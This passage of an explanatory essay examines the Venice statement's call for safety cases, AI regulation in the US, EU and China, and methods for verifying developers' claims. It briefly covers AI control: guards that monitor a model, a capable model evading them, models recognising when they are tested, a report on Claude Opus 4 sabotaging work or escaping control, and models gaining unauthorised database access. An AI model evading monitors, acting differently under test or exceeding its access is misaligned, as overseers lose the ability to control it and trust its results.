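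The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they often don't. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), real queries may be more likely to cause failures than test queries, and there are often orders of magnitude more of them. Malicious users also search for whatever works, so their attempts are not a random sample. The paper partly addresses the difference in scale by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then using the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures at much greater volume. This method needs far fewer trials, but it cannot cover a kind of misuse that the testers never thought of.

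### Two definitions of a safety case

Two published versions of the Venice statement set different standards for the safety case. In the text archived by AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policy documents, IDAIS defines it as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. In the version Gardels published in *Noema*, developers must show that the design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner".

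The AGORA wording specifies a method and an audience but no level of risk. The *Noema* wording calls for low risk but gives no figure and doesn't mention the scientific community. A careful argument with few numbers could meet the *Noema* standard but not the AGORA one.

Anthropic published something of this kind in 2025, a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work or escape control. Sam Bowman, who had signed the Venice statement, was a co-author. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the reasoning. The report explains its argument openly, as the *Noema* wording requires, but its conclusion is a judgement rather than a calculated probability.

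### Can current models meet either standard?

Bloomfield and Rushby's work gives good reason to doubt that any current model could meet the AGORA standard by itself. Confidence in an aircraft comes from knowing how its parts work, but a large neural network is shaped by training rather than designed part by part, and its inner workings are largely opaque. Developers therefore have to rely on tests, and finding no failures in tests proves little. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative.

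They suggest relying less on the model and more on the system around it. Simpler components, some of them conventional software that engineers can check thoroughly, monitor the model and block dangerous actions. Suppose a model attempts something harmful once in 1,000 uses, and a guard misses one attempt in 1,000. Harm then gets through once in a million uses. If the true rates are low enough, testers can check each figure with about 3,000 failure-free trials, for a total of 6,000 instead of the 3 million needed to test the combined rate directly.

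The multiplication is valid only if the guard's misses are independent of what the model attempts. A capable model trying to evade the guard would produce exactly the attempts that the guard misses. Guards also protect only the systems they are attached to, so they offer little protection against a model that anyone can download and run without them. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that the approach of recovering from failures does not directly apply where a failure would be irreversible. Several of the Beijing red lines concern such failures.

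Developers could once make the easier argument that their models were too weak to do serious harm. That argument is now largely unavailable for cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A developer today could probably make an honest case, in the *Noema* sense, for a model with safeguards and limited uses. But developers cannot yet produce a calculation that would convince scientists in general that a leading model is safe in every use.

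The requirement still has some use, because when a developer cannot complete the case, both the developer and the authority learn which claim lacks evidence. But if a state requires a case that nobody can make, it in effect bans models above the threshold, and the signatories did not discuss whether they would accept that.

### From company promises to law

The companies' frameworks predate the Venice statement. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. The signatories described their proposal as building on such commitments. The frameworks contain capability tests and thresholds, and they call for stricter safeguards when a model exceeds a threshold. They don't give any outside authority the power to hold a company to its thresholds or stop it from changing them.

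In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. The company argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. A single company's promise cannot solve this public-goods problem. A state that required expert approval could impose the same pause on every developer under its jurisdiction, though not on those abroad.

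The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that at a White House meeting in August, officials and leading companies tried to end the confusion over rules for frontier models. A private rulebook is hard to reconcile with either definition of a safety case, because outside scientists cannot judge whether a model passed for good reasons.

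On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open whether these steps should later become law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum internal standards for their safety controls. Each company writes its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

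The accord includes the Venice statement's idea of an independent audit, but it lacks common thresholds, a safety case for each model and any outside approval. Two weeks before it was signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had told the Senate that audits must be mandatory as well as independent. One of those groups, FAR.AI, had hosted the Venice meeting through its project, the Safe AI Forum.

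State law goes further than the accord in some respects. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework with their own risk thresholds, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify", since companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's usual 15 days. Like the Venice framework, both laws include risk thresholds and incident reporting, but neither requires independent audits or expert approval before release.

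Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar links the Venice statement to the California law. He signed the statement and co-led the expert report that first set out the "trust but verify" approach. That makes some influence plausible, but the report drew on many other sources, and California chose a weaker scheme than the one in the statement.

Three proposals in Congress would add the missing power to stop a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

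- **The FRONTIER Act** would use independent verification organisations and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the original version as requiring independent audits and transparency reports.
- **The MONITOR Act** would make approval a condition of release, which turns the "could" of the Venice text into a "must". It too leaves the testing to independent organisations.
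- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as public use. It would set binding standards, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to submit a safety case in any of the three. If the final texts rely on tests alone, they will have the weakness that the Venice signatories pointed out. The approval step also requires enough people to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposed framework, warns that such a requirement binds only as far as the federal testing centre can keep up with new releases. It adds that, with only about five leading laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

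Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Companies that sign it give the European Commission a report on each such model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. That report is the closest equivalent in current regulation to the safety case in the Venice statement. However, the EU rules do not require approval before release, and the Act presumes that a model is in the top class based on the computing power used to train it rather than its capabilities. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, but as with Cuéllar, the link is personal, and no clause is known to come from Venice.

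The closest counterpart in China is voluntary. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk management framework in July 2025, the same month IDAIS renewed its call in Shanghai for safety assurance. The framework combines red lines with "yellow lines" that work much like early-warning thresholds. Developers can release a model that stays below the yellow lines with routine monitoring. If it crosses a yellow line, they need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and if it crosses a red line, they should suspend development or release. The laboratory tested recent models that summer and found that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red line.

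Two of the laboratory's researchers, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, had signed the statement in Venice. Their framework has the thresholds and monitoring that the signatories wanted, but it does not require outside experts to approve a model, and no law requires Chinese developers to use it. The signatories had also hoped that states would recognise one another's frameworks. An American or European regulator would then have to accept a Chinese laboratory's finding that a model is below the yellow line, and would need a way to check it.

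## Independent research on safety and verification

The Venice signatories' third proposal called for research into better ways of checking developers' safety claims. A regulator who does not want to rely on a foreign laboratory's test results has to repeat the tests. According to IDAIS, the new methods would first allow a state to check a developer's test results and whether the safeguards in its safety case are in place. Later, they might allow one state to check another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agreement may be politically possible only if each state can tell whether the others are complying.

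### The funds and their size

The signatories wanted a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for this work and for basic safety research. The two published versions of the statement differ on how large the funds should be. In the version Gardels published in *Noema*, they would eventually amount to a third of spending on AI research and development. In the text archived by AGORA, they would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on it.

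Neither version sets a date, divides the cost among states or specifies who would run the funds. Without an agreed division, states would have an incentive to let others pay.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* projects that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, or several hundred billion dollars. Much of that pays for chips and buildings, so the research budget is smaller, but a third of that budget could still be tens of billions of dollars a year. The document also says that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. All four conveners of the Venice meeting sat on the document's steering committee, so they still saw a large gap nearly two years after the meeting.

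The statement is also inconsistent about who should fund the research. Its short version names governments and philanthropists, to keep the research independent, but the longer version adds corporations. There is a good case for charging the companies that create the risk, but researchers may hesitate to expose a donor's faults if the donor can stop paying. A compulsory levy would therefore be safer than gifts.

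### Independent audits

The signatories named three routes to comprehensive verification: independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms on AI chips. Audits are the closest to everyday use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The company would have to give them access to its models' internals, training processes, use of computing power and governance records, and let them interview staff, but it would not have to publish any of this. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

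Suppose a company claims in its safety case that a filter screens every request, but has switched the filter off for one large customer to save money. Readers of the published test results would not be able to tell. An auditor could find out by comparing the system's settings with the safety case, or by asking the engineers who run it.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. They recommend level 2, which relies less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Current audits are therefore weakest against deliberate deception, which is what rival states fear most from each other. The Singapore Consensus calls the field "still immature". It also notes that some models have begun to recognise when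 someone is testing them, which means that even an honest company may give an auditor misleading results.

### Software records

An audit trail is a record that a developer makes as it works and cannot change later without detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a method for keeping one during training, called proof-of-learning. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. The developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks an interval, repeats the training from the saved copy with the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. To protect the record, the chips could send a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anything in the copy changes, to a server that the inspector trusts.

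The inspector can replay a random sample of intervals instead of repeating the whole run. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to safety tests, 60 replays give a 95% chance of catching a developer who has falsified 5% of the intervals. If only one interval in 1,000 is false, the inspector needs about 3,000 replays for the same chance.

A replay requires the weights and the training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. One proposed solution is for the inspector to run the comparison on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists building such clusters among the unsolved tasks, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a replay. Ansari also lists proof-of-learning among the methods that still need research and development.

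Other records reveal less but are easier to collect. Classifiers that examine power use and network traffic have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, though Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a whole cluster's traffic with the outside world where it leaves the data centre. Inspectors would get raw evidence of what the cluster did but would still have to work out whether that complied with the rules.

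### Mechanisms on AI chips

A chip could count its own operations and report only the total, so a company would disclose much less than in a replay. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. A stronger design puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. If someone opens the case, the processor erases its secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign valid reports and an inspector would notice.

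No such chip is ready for use in a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

Checking a chip's location doesn't show what the chip computes, but it is easier, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a coded challenge from a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and more servers can narrow down the area. According to Ansari, setting up and running a network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

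### What a chip count can show

Even without new chips, an inspector can count the chips in a data centre to estimate how long a training run would take there. Suppose the site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and training uses 40% of that capacity on average. The site then performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days.

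Suppose the developer declares a run that lasted 100 days. At 40% utilisation the site could have performed about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and even at full capacity only 8.6 × 10^25, so the run cannot have reached 10^26. If the developer declares a run of only 10^25 operations, the inspector can ask what else the chips were used for during that time. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Power meters could help to check whether the chips were idle, but small diversions can fall within the margin of error. If the inspector's estimate is accurate to within 5%, the developer could hide about 6 × 10^24 operations in a year, which is more than half of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

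The count also leaves out chips the inspector does not know about. A second, undeclared site of the same size would cut the run to 145 days if the two sites worked together. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a site must be for outsiders to miss it. The table combines their findings with the speeds in the example.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Time for 10^26 operations | Visible signs |
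|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | Hard to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 289 days | Cooling plant unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive outside |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 chips if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a site at the upper end of that range could finish the run in a month. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

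Smaller sites look harmless on their own, but an operator could link them. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Better algorithms also reduce how many operations a dangerous model requires, so an inspector would have to look for ever smaller sites. Many chips are already missing from official records. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 45 sites like the one in the example.

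The size of a training run does not show whether the model is safe. A small model trained on virus genomes may be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is not developed enough for a discussion based on approved safety cases. The Venice signatories wanted verification of the safety cases themselves. An inspector can confirm the facts in a safety case, such as whether a filter is running, but confirming them does not strengthen a weak argument built on them.

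### Several checks at once

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. The first three are security features on chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could start using the layers that depend on people with little preparation, but a cheat could probably get around the technical ones until research has advanced considerably.

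If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. For the three layers that depend on people, the chance would be about 66%. The real figures could be lower, because one precaution can defeat several layers at once. For example, keeping a military project's staff small and loyal makes both whistleblowing and revealing interviews less likely.

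### The arms-control precedent

The signatories pointed out that trusted verification had allowed rival states to make agreements before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives two examples. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification methods, which helped advance arms-control talks. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they have agreed on in advance. The observed state may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Data-centre inspectors could work under similar limits, using instruments that record only what both sides have agreed to measure.

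However, an inspector can count missiles and watch someone destroy them, whereas a trained model is a file, and deleting one copy does not show that there are no others. Much of the research therefore concerns chips, which are more like nuclear material because they are physical and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military use, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of its tools as a possible model for AI governance. Ansari recommends adopting the agency's standard, under which equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can see that someone has tampered with it.

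But the comparison with nuclear material also has limits. The same chips can be used to run a hospital's software or to train a cyberweapon. To tell which, an inspector has to learn something about the work, most of which is confidential. Nuclear inspectors have also had decades to refine their methods, while AI verification has had only a few years of serious attention.

### Safety research between rivals

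Some of the cooperation that the signatories wanted states to "carve out" from their rivalry already exists among researchers. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. Governments have also occasionally shared safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

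The paper compares four areas of possible cooperation and rates verification and shared protocols as easier than joint infrastructure and joint evaluations. Verification mostly confirms existing claims, so it should do little to advance capabilities, and protocols record what both sides already know. Shared computers could help a rival build dangerous systems, and tests for biological or nuclear dangers may involve state secrets.

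Verification has its own risks. An inspector may learn how a data centre protects itself, and a state that helps design a verification device could build in a backdoor to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, but Baker and colleagues warn that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

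The same paper cites the Venice meeting for proposing verification as a field of cooperation, which is rare written evidence of the meeting's influence. However, four of the paper's 22 authors had signed the statement, two of them as staff of the Safe AI Forum. The citation therefore shows that signatories continued to work on the idea, but it does not show that they had persuaded any government.

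The Singapore Consensus is better evidence that scientists from rival countries can set a research agenda together. It began with a conference in April 2025, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition. Six of the 14 members of its steering committee had signed the Venice statement. Unlike the Venice signatories, its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, though all took part as individuals. It identifies verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where rivals can cooperate. It also prioritizes hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets. It does not commit anyone to funding the research it recommends.

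Chip tracking shows how hard it is to separate verification from rivalry. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to use location signals, inspections or other means to check that advanced chips have not reached China illegally. Its co-sponsor Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had called them "potentially infeasible". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed by a House committee allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits, so a smuggler could move the evidence before inspectors arrive.

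In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add this and other chip controls to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, American companies will gain experience with a technique that an AI treaty could use. But China will have first encountered the technique as a way to enforce American export controls, so it will probably want to help design any version it is asked to trust.
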